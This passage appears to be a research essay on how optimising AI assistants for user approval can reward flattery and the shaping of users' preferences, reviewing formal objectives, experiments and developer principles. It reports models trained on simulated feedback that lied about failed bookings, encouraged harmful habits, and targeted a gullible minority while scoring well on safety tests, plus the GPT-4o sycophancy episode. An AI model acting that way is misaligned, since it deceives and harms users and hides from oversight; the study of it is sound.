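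The mathematics doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same structure. The Decider might be an accountant who files people's tax returns, and the Helper a course that teaches them to do it. Someone who tries the accountant may lose all interest in the course, and few people would call that manipulation. Because θ includes beliefs as well as preferences, the model also doesn't distinguish a user who has been misled from one who has acquired a new taste.

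### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The table shows what each would favour in the invented example, assuming people with no assistant would keep their starting preferences.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Decider, 15 to 14 | Rewards making people easier to please |
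| Final reward | The person's at the end | Decider, 18 to 14 | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Helper, 14 to 12 | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Helper, 14 to 12 | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Helper | May permit almost nothing |
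| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Helper at the start | Still rewards influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | A set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | The designer has to defend the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Whichever is in use | Often recommends doing nothing |

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is the researchers' own proposal. It accepts a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as inaction under the preferences of every reachable cognitive state. From the accepted policies, it selects one that no other accepted policy can beat in one cognitive state without scoring lower in another. The table entry treats the current assistant as the inaction policy. A switch from the Helper to the Decider would then fail the test under the starting preferences, and a switch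 back would fail under the changed preferences.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks rewarding undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that optimizes initial reward, which goes by his initial preferences, will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he loses 10 points per step by his new preferences. So a system can have an incentive to change people's preferences even when its objective ignores the new ones.

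Carroll and colleagues liken training on human feedback to final reward, because people judge a reply after it may have persuaded or flattered them. They also list it under myopic reward. Thumbs ratings fit the first description because users rate an exchange in the frame of mind it has produced. They fit the second because nobody normally credits that exchange with the ratings the user gives a month later.

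The Decider can benefit even without this delayed credit. Suppose the company gives each assistant to half its users and trains a reward model on the scores from month two. The Decider averages 9 and the Helper averages 7, so the next version will decide for everyone. The company can't tell from the scores that the 9s came from people the Decider had changed. Former Helper users would give the new version only a 6 at first, but a company that waited a month would see their scores rise to 9 too.

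### Early experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, on approval from simulated users. They mostly used the same model to play the users. In each round, the latest version of the assistant talked to these users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained it on the results.

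The conversations covered four kinds of use, and the model learned harmful behaviour in all of them within a few rounds. When users asked for support with a problem such as drug use, it encouraged the habit if they wanted encouragement. When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it often falsely said the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. It left out the drawbacks of risky actions users were considering and agreed with extreme political opinions.

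The researchers then made only some of the users in the support conversations "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when these were 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. An assistant could outscore the Helper in the same way, by making decisions only for susceptible users. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this behaviour.

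The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before.

The users in these experiments were simulated, which limits what the results show about real people. The descriptions of the gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real users may give fewer clues. Williams and colleagues argue that their findings matter as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show how easily a model would find those users.

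The conversations also lasted only one or two turns, so no user's standards changed gradually. The model mostly learned to exploit weaknesses the simulated users already had. The advice about risky actions came closest to the full loop, because it affected what users did and so how they rated later replies. But the users were set up to enjoy the harmful action, which the researchers admit was unrealistic.

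### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A few months later, a similar problem appeared with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users and, according to the company, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added the reward signal based on thumbs ratings and had also changed memory and how the model used recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings probably contributed to this. Because several things changed at once, nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

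Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block releases over such concerns even when trial results looked good.

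The episode does not show the whole loop, because OpenAI began the rollback within days, too soon for the update to have changed users and for their new ratings to have been used in training. Earlier versions of ChatGPT may have made people used to agreement, but an existing taste for it is enough to explain what happened.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead. Whether that helps depends on how users change. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less. Counting later satisfaction would correctly penalise clickbait. It would also penalise flattery if people got tired of it, and users in the month-long British experiment did find the warm versions less engaging over time.

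But long-term satisfaction favours the Decider, because its users become happier with it the longer they depend on it. A longer horizon also gives a system time to influence users in ways that take many steps. So the remedy helps with harms that users come to resent, but it could worsen harms that they come to like.

### Do preference models favour disempowering replies?

Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model of the kind developers use as a reward in training. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with an invitation to disempower the user, for instance by confirming a claim or telling them what to do. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which supported disempowerment.

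The test used best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model scores N replies and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. A larger N gives the scores more influence, which imitates stronger training without changing the assistant. The researchers compared the real preference model with two artificial ones, one that always picked a disempowering reply where it could and one that always avoided them where it could. If half of all replies were disempowering, then with N = 5 the avoiding model would pick a disempowering reply 1 time in 32, and the other model 31 times in 32.

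The real preference model barely changed the rate. So on these prompts, training an assistant with this model would not push it strongly towards disempowerment, despite the concern that users' thumbs ratings might have raised. It also would not do much to correct an assistant that already disempowered users.

The result has several limitations. Developers had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and a model fitted to thumbs ratings alone might behave differently. The preference model sometimes scored disempowering replies above the alternatives, so the flat average may hide opposite preferences on different prompts. Opus's judgements were also noisy. It sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason, or because one of two replies with identical advice added something like "but you know best". The test involved no users, so it could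 not detect an effect that depends on users changing.

If the loop operates in practice, disempowering conversations should become more common over time. They did in the Claude feedback data, even within the riskiest topics, but Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to reveal their troubles. Better models may also have made fewer simple mistakes, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those that users rated. Signs of actualised disempowerment became rarer again towards the end of the period, which would be unexpected if the loop were steadily strengthening.

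Developers can also train an assistant against behavior that users like. Anthropic's later training against sycophancy in relationship advice did not depend on users coming to dislike flattery.

### Should earlier preferences count?

A company that knew its assistant had changed people would still have to decide whether to aim for the approval of their earlier or later selves. Their earlier preferences are an attractive guide because the assistant had not yet affected them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order her some. If the assistant obeys the later request, it fails to give Alice the help she first asked for.

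But earlier preferences can be bad. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. If it keeps serving those preferences, it will encourage the thoughts he might otherwise have come to question.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to study the cost of holding people to their past. Each user has values V, and the assistant keeps a record M of what those values have been. E stands for the values that work best in the current social environment. In the simplest version, V and M change at the rates

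dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull towards the recorded values, w is the speed at which the user learns from the environment, and λ is the speed at which the assistant updates its record. If E moves at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing behind it by a distance of

(v / w)(1 + α / λ).

Without the assistant's pull, the distance would be v / w. At the model's default settings, α and λ are equal, so the assistant doubles that distance. Updating the record four times as fast would reduce the increase to a quarter of its size. A user's utility in the model falls with distance from E, so a stronger pull towards the past always lowers utility.

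This conclusion follows largely from the assumptions that the assistant can only pull people backwards and that keeping up with society counts as doing well. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary, but a person who stayed tolerant in an increasingly intolerant society would score badly in their model.

In the model, users keep relying on the assistant as long as its record is close to their current values, no matter how far both have drifted from E. The researchers call this a trust trap, and sycophancy deepens it by hiding any mismatch between user and assistant. They suggest that the assistant should reduce its influence when a user falls behind. But a developer would have to know which values suit the times, and the user's satisfaction would not reveal that.

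### Should later preferences count?

Later preferences have the benefit of experience. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) make them one consideration among several. They propose that an AI system aim for its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints. One is reflective endorsement, which limits how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back at the end. The Decider would pass this constraint, because its users look back and prefer it by 9 to 5.

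Another constraint, bounded influence, limits how far and how fast the system may move people's preferences away from a baseline. If we measure the change by summing the differences in scores, the Decider moves its users by 3 + 2 = 5 points and the Helper by none, so a limit of 4 would exclude the Decider. But it would also exclude a teacher who changed a student's tastes as much. Kanwal and Tran therefore let the baseline vary, and suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They also concede that leaving people alone is the wrong baseline where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. The women's groups that Nussbaum admired changed their members' preferences a great deal.

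Epistemic integrity is more useful here. It requires that the beliefs behind a person's preferences not become less accurate. If users rate the Decider at 9 because they wrongly think it understands their partners, the Decider fails this test even if their preferences have barely changed. Many high ratings seem to rest on false beliefs, so this constraint would probably exclude many highly rated assistants. It would not exclude a Decider whose users fully understood it and had come to enjoy not deciding.

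Of the remaining two constraints, inner coherence limits conflict between a person's short-term wants and their deeper commitments. The other requires the system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want, which counts against an assistant that leaves users unable to go back to deciding for themselves. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limits or the methods of measurement, so their proposal is more a list of things to protect than a rule a company could apply now.

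### Better-informed preferences and a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider using the preferences people would have if they were better informed or had thought harder. This works when preferences change because people learn. If users learned how little Decider knew about their partners, their scores might return to 6 and 7, and a company could aim for those scores.

But sometimes people's values change, and learning the missing facts would not change them back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Sen and Nussbaum, mention preferences that adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and argue that the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. A user who has come to find decisions tiresome may know everything relevant about both assistants.

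The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed another approach, which gives some weight to each of a person's past, present and future selves. In the invented example, Decider users give it a total of 12 by their starting preferences and 18 by their later ones, while Helper users give theirs 14 by both. With equal weights the Decider wins by 15 to 14, and the Helper wins only if the starting preferences get more than two-thirds of the weight. The scores provide no reason to choose one weight over another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that this approach treats a person as a collection of moments and overlooks what unites those moments into one life.

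People also have opinions about how their preferences should change. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call these preference-change preferences. Drawing on Colburn, they accept learning and deliberate character planning but reject influences that people cannot recognise. A company could ask new users whether they would mind coming to depend on an assistant for decisions. Their answers would be about the change itself, which Carroll and colleagues' reward functions cannot score directly. But people may judge a change poorly before they have been through it, and afterwards they may judge it by standards it gave them.

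Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the final target should be the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should work out together, rather than anyone's preferences. We already judge some human helpers this way. A solicitor who deliberately left clients unable to understand their own affairs would be a bad one, even if the clients were delighted. Such standards could rule out the Decider for some decisions and allow it for others, such as what to cook, without our first having to decide which month's scores to believe.

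Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, asks whether a personalised adviser should hold on to the values a user started with or follow the values they have now. Lang thinks it should do neither automatically, but should point out the discrepancy and reason about it with the user. A Decider that noticed someone no longer settled any quarrel alone could ask whether they no longer wanted to or had just found it easier not to. But the assistant may have caused the change, and the way it asks could also shape the answer.

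## How could one tell shaped approval from approval worth trusting?

An assistant that asks users whether they still want its help may influence their answer, so a company that doubts its ratings needs evidence from outside the conversation. Researchers can ask users to judge the assistant again after they have learned more, found someone else to talk to or spent time away from it. They can also ask whether users are glad that they want the assistant's help, or measure what users can do instead of asking their opinion. Each check detects only some of the ways approval can mislead.

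### Asking again later

The simplest check is to ask users a week or a month later whether they regret following the advice. By then they may have discovered what the assistant got wrong, which is why the argument from false belief and theories of welfare that count only informed desires both support this check. Regret counts against the original rating when it is based on such a discovery.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with shopping advice. They trained two versions of a small open model, Llama-3-8B, with another language model playing the customers. One version learned from feedback the customers gave right after the conversation, and the other from feedback they gave after seeing a simulation of how their purchase turned out.

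Two hundred people then used one version or the other. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot whether a product met it. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on hindsight verdicts |
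|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

True utility was −1 if the person bought a product that lacked the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid. The two versions looked equally good on first ratings, but those ratings were significantly correlated with true utility only for the version trained on hindsight. How far a rating can be trusted therefore depends partly on how the company trained the assistant.

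Liang and colleagues explain the result by comparing two averages. Let s be the state of the world, θ the user's preferences and U(s, θ) how well things turn out for the user by those preferences. Then

immediate value = average of U(s, θ) over what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U(s, θ) over what a separate model of the world predicts.

An assistant can increase the immediate value by raising the user's hopes, but this cannot increase the hindsight value if the separate model does not see the conversation. However, both lines use the same θ, so the method corrects for false beliefs and takes preferences as given. Like a measure of long-term satisfaction, it would miss users who have come to enjoy having their decisions made for them.

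The method is also harder to apply to personal advice. In the shopping experiment, researchers could check the chatbot's claims against a table of product features, but they would have no comparable record for a user's sister. A simulation of how she would react to a scripted message would have to rely on the user's description of her, which may be the same one-sided account that misled the assistant.

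Real regret can mislead too. A user may regret sending an apology because it got a cold reply, even though the advice to send it was sound. Other users never see the relevant outcome. Shoppers who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, and someone who follows an assistant's advice not to apologise never learns how an apology would have gone. In the Claude data, most users who had acted on a distorted belief still held it. Sharma and colleagues compare unnoticed distortion to losing oneself in a relationship, which people may recognise only years later.

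Regret is much stronger evidence that advice was bad than a lack of regret is that it was good. Suppose that 10 per cent of users received bad advice, and that 30 per cent of them regret it after a week, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. A user's regret then raises the chance that the advice was bad from 10 to 40 per cent, whereas a lack of regret lowers it only to about 8 per cent.

### Telling users how the reply came about

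Colburn's test for covert influence supports a different follow-up, in which researchers reveal the influence and ask users again whether they approve. Researchers could tell users that the assistant tends to agree with people, but many will assume this applies to somebody else. A demonstration would be harder to dismiss. For example, after a user rates a reply about an argument with their sister, researchers could give the assistant the sister's version and let the user watch it take her side.

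It would count against the original rating if the user lowered it, or kept it but gave a different reason, so researchers would need to record users' reasons before and after the demonstration. Even then, the result may apply only to some ratings. Bruckner objects that Colburn overlooks the difference between what first caused a preference and what keeps it going. A user may have started confiding in an assistant because it flattered them, and continued because putting a worry into words calms them. Learning about the flattery might discredit their early ratings but not their recent ones.

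The demonstration can also lower ratings of good advice, because it makes people suspicious or because they guess what the researchers hope to hear. To allow for this, researchers should also show it to people who received candid replies. If ratings fall by 2 points for flattering replies and 1.5 points for candid ones, only half a point of the drop is due to the flattery.

Cheng and colleagues' experiment on the source of a reply suggested that a lower rating does not prove the influence has gone, either. A user might mark down a flattering reply and still believe that their sister was in the wrong.

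### Offering a real alternative

Elster's account makes it important to see how users respond when they get access to something they thought they could not have. Researchers could offer a randomly chosen group free appointments with a counsellor and compare their later ratings with everyone else's. The offer has to be real, and users have to believe it, since people adapt to what they think is possible. A list of helpline numbers would not be enough for someone who has already called them and found the lines busy.

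If users who dismissed counselling stop dismissing it and become less enthusiastic about the assistant, adaptation plausibly explains their earlier approval. If they say they would always have preferred a counsellor, Baber's explanation fits better, and their approval meant only that the assistant was the best they could get.

Researchers should compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. Comparing people who accept the offer with people who decline it would be misleading, because those who accept may have been less satisfied to begin with. Suppose that 30 per cent accept and that the assistant's average rating is 0.6 points lower in the whole group that received the offer. If the offer affected only those who accepted, it must have lowered their ratings by 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 points on average.

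Elster's account gives a reason to doubt that assumption. A person who knows a counsellor is available may stop belittling counselling without making an appointment. The figure for the whole group is safer, though it mixes people who tried counselling with people who only learned they could.

The quality of the alternative also matters, because a poor counsellor could make a mediocre assistant look excellent. Nussbaum would expect some people to turn down even a good counsellor, because they have never learned to want that sort of help or do not think they deserve it. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the assistant was the better choice, particularly if nobody has encouraged the person to try anything else.

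### Taking a break

Economists have tested this check on social media. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). These people spent more time with friends and family, knew less about the news and reported slightly higher well-being than those who stayed. Afterwards, they used Facebook less than the others and put a lower price on access to it. An experiment led by Allcott and Gentzkow before the 2020 election also found that people felt slightly better after leaving Facebook or Instagram for several weeks.

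People have more at stake when they name the payment they would accept to give up Facebook than when they give a thumbs-up, yet that payment fell after a month away. People who use a product every day may have forgotten what they would otherwise do with the time, so they compare the product with an alternative they picture poorly.

People kept using Facebook less after the break ended. Learning, or the loss of a habit, explains this better than sour grapes, in which people talk themselves out of wanting what they cannot have. On Elster's account, a preference formed that way should fade once the option is back.

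A similar experiment with assistants would pay some regular users to stop for a month and then restore their access. Their earlier ratings would be less credible if they lost interest for good, or if they felt a strong urge to return but took little pleasure in returning. Kirk and colleagues looked for this second pattern, a split between wanting and liking. Nussbaum's account also supports the check, because she gives more weight to people who have lived both with and without something.

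Missing the assistant during a break proves little by itself. People also miss their glasses badly when they can't find them, and this doesn't mean the glasses have corrupted their preferences. People may also switch to another company's assistant during the break, which defeats its purpose. The 2018 Facebook experiment included only people willing to leave for about $100, so its results may not hold for the most attached users. Volunteers for a month without ChatGPT would probably be unrepresentative in the same way.

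Researchers also should not impose a break on everyone. A person who relies on an assistant because they have nobody else could be worse off without it, and a low mood during the break would show only that they had lost their best option. Sharma and colleagues note that for people in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment. Researchers would have to exclude such people or give them other support, although their ratings may be among the hardest to interpret.

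### Asking whether users endorse the preference

A user can like an assistant's verdicts and still dislike being someone who wants them. Bruckner's criterion uses this difference by counting an adaptive preference as rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. Bruckner has since said that the reflection must cover both what the person prefers and how they came to prefer it. A company applying the criterion would ask whether someone enjoys having an assistant settle their arguments, and also whether they are content to want this, given that the wish grew over six months in which the assistant nearly always took their side.

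A rating passes this check if the user endorses the preference behind it, even if that preference arose because they had few options. If they disown the preference, that counts against the rating. This check is less strict than Elster's, and using it respects people who have thought about their situation and accepted it.

The criterion concerns what people would endorse if they considered the matter properly, but they may answer a survey question without much reflection. Researchers could get more considered answers by explaining to users how the preference developed, letting them discuss it with someone who has no stake in the answer, and asking again after a few days. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time, as people do in their relationships. That might help users notice a problem, but the assistant is a poor choice of interviewer when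 its own influence is in question.

Whatever shaped a person's preference may also have shaped their endorsement of it, as it did for Friedman's obedient wife. A user who has learned to distrust their own judgement may sincerely approve of letting an assistant judge for them.

Disowning a preference can be just as misleading. A man who grew up believing that men should keep their troubles to themselves might find it a relief to talk to an assistant about his divorce, but say he wishes he did not want these conversations. His approval would fail the endorsement test. Yet his upbringing may have distorted his wish to be rid of the preference, rather than the preference itself, which may do him good.

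### Measuring what users can do

Nussbaum's account suggests setting approval aside and checking whether users can still judge, write and keep up friendships. Researchers can examine the assistant's behaviour or the user's abilities, and they have studied the former far more.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they think support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. A language model wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour. Another model marked every reply, starting at ten points and deducting for faults. For example, when a student wanted guidance without the answer, a reply that gave the answer lost seven points.

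| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoids value manipulation | Gives weight to an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, over a benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Corrects misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defers important decisions | Asks for a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
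| Encourages learning | Wants help to work something out | 33.5% |
| Maintains social boundaries | Proposes that the assistant become, say, a romantic partner | 33.0% |

On important decisions, models typically hesitated and then recommended an option anyway. Anthropic's models scored 59.5 per cent on leaving such decisions to users, and xAI's scored 17.8 per cent. But Anthropic's models scored lowest of any developer's, at 25.1 per cent, on respecting a user's unusual values, so an assistant can leave decisions to users while nudging them towards conventional aims. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones were not always better. Three Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on social boundaries, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7 per cent.

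These scores avoid the problem of shaped approval because they do not depend on whether users were pleased, but they do depend on contested ideas about what users need. When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, they agreed only weakly with one another, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The marking model agreed better with their average, at 0.58, but a model can match the average opinion even when people disagree. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that some users will reasonably prefer a low-scoring assistant, and they warn developers against using the scores as a training target.

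The benchmark also covers only single replies to simulated users, so it cannot show how months of use affect people. To find that out, researchers could ask people to write a difficult message without help before they start using an assistant and again a year later. Judges who did not know which message came first could assess whether each was clear, honest and fair to the other person. Researchers could also ask participants' friends whether the participants still listen and can take disagreement. They would need a comparison group that did not use the assistant, because people's skills and friendships change anyway.

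If approval stayed high while these abilities declined, the ratings would have failed to reveal a loss that matters to Nussbaum. The tests should measure what users can do when they try, since Nussbaum does not object if they choose to delegate. But a decline is not always a harm. A user may write worse letters because they now phone people, or see fewer friends because they have left a group that treated them badly. Somebody has to decide which abilities matter, and users deserve a say.

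### An experiment on time and disclosure

Each check can mislead on its own, so it helps to combine two. Suppose researchers recruit people who have never used a particular agreeable assistant and randomly assign them to four groups. Two groups use it for eight weeks, and two use it only on the last day. On that day, everyone describes a conflict of their own, reads the assistant's reply and scores it out of ten. Just before scoring, one group in each pair watches a demonstration in which the assistant sides with whichever person in a conflict is talking to it.

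The table gives invented average scores under three explanations of approval.

| Explanation | One day, no demonstration | One day, demonstration | Eight weeks, no demonstration | Eight weeks, demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple flattery | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Learning | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Adaptation | 7 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

If approval is only a response to flattery, eight weeks make no difference. People like the reply until they see that the assistant would have said the same to their opponent, and then they rate it two points lower.

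If people learn over the eight weeks what the assistant is good for, such as helping them find the right words, they rate it a point higher. They care about candour as much as newcomers do, so the demonstration still lowers their rating by two points.

Adaptation here means people have come to want what the assistant gives them. They now care less about candour, so the demonstration no longer bothers them. The evidence for adaptation is that the demonstration's effect changes by (8 − 8) − (5 − 7) = 2 points. If people had only learned, the change would be (6 − 8) − (5 − 7) = 0. To test adaptation in Elster's narrower sense, researchers would also have to randomly vary whether people had someone else to turn to.

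A company that ran the demonstration only on long-term users would see scores hold steady at 8 in the adaptation row and wrongly conclude that nothing had influenced these users without their knowledge. The users know about the flattery, but the company would have to compare them with newcomers to learn that they used to mind it.

The same pattern could also appear if long-term users have already noticed that the assistant agrees with everyone, and so learn nothing new from the demonstration. To rule this out, researchers should ask everyone beforehand how often they think the assistant would side with the other person. They should also measure directly how much candour matters to people by having them choose between a reply labelled candid and one labelled agreeable.

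Real differences would also be much smaller than two points. The month-long experiments mostly found effects of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an overall effect of the demonstration that small. Detecting an equally small difference in that effect between newcomers and long-term users would take four times as many people, or more than 3,100 in total.

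As in the month-long ChatGPT experiment, long-term scores could rise because less satisfied users dropped out, even if nobody had changed. Researchers should therefore ask everyone they recruited for a final score, including those who stopped using the assistant.

### What a developer may do with a rating that fails

Suppose a user relies on an assistant to write every message to her husband and gives each one a thumbs-up. But several checks suggest that her approval is a poor guide to how she is doing. The company could give such ratings less weight when it trains the next version. It could also have the assistant refuse to write the next message, or quietly write something other than what she asked for. These responses need very different justifications.

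In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon (2020) distinguishes preferences that are a bad guide to a person's own interests from those that are a bad guide to policy. This distinction helps to separate shaped approval from approval worth trusting. Training resembles policy because it affects millions of people who never gave the rating. A company can therefore decide that a user's approval of a message to her husband should not influence how the assistant treats other people, without claiming to know better than she does what to send him.

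Giving a user's rating less weight reduces their influence over the product. If a company discounted every rating from isolated people, the next version would suit people with plenty of friends. The company would do better to discount any user's approval of particular behaviours, such as confidently diagnosing someone who is not in the conversation. It should examine negative ratings just as closely, including those from users who have got used to receiving instructions and mark the assistant down for asking a sensible question.

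Overriding a request is harder to defend, because the checks give evidence about groups, and most give little evidence about one woman and one message. She may be choosing well among bad options, a possibility Khader thinks observers overlook. Before writing what she wants, the assistant can still say that the draft sounds colder than she may intend, or ask what she hopes will happen.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published principles along these lines. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and is also used in training. It rejects the idea that helpfulness means pleasing the user. It says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and, if it disagrees, voice its concern and then help in the way they want. Claude should also give weight to users' long-term flourishing "without being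 paternalistic or dishonest". According to the document, it matters whether users who rely on Claude would endorse that reliance if they reflected on it.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, whose October 2026 version has human agency as one of its five core values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that warns against optimising for immediate approval, and equally against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. Its example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think, but must not treat its prediction of the user's decision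 as a decision the user has already made.

The two companies agree that an assistant should look beyond immediate approval and leave the decision to the user, but they differ somewhat in the standard they compare that approval with. The Model Spec passage uses how the user might respond with more information or more time to think. This is close to Bruckner's criterion and has the same weakness when the assistant has shaped the user's reflection. Anthropic's constitution uses flourishing, which can in principle account for losses that the user would never complain about. But someone then has to decide what flourishing consists of, and Nussbaum's critics would ask who should decide.

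Hard cases will test both sets of principles. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and give little guidance where the values conflict. An angry email is a fairly easy case, because most people have regretted sending one. It is less clear how often an assistant should raise its concern with someone who has used it for every message for a year, is happy with the arrangement, and has twice told it to stop asking.

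The companies also have a financial interest in the answer. Askell and colleagues write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, and that this success is central to the company's mission. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Deciding which time is beneficial is difficult, and if the company relies on approval ratings to decide, the commitment will permit whatever users have come to like.

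A developer could misuse the checks. It might cite respect for users' choices to keep a flattering assistant that sells well, or dismiss complaints about an unpopular change as the product of unhealthy attachment. It could guard against both by announcing, before seeing any results, which checks it will run and what result would lead it to discount a rating. Outside researchers could then run the checks themselves. Sturgeon and colleagues have published test materials that already let them check the assistant's behaviour. Researchers would also need to follow users over time to check regret, breaks and skills, which is difficult without the company's cooperation.
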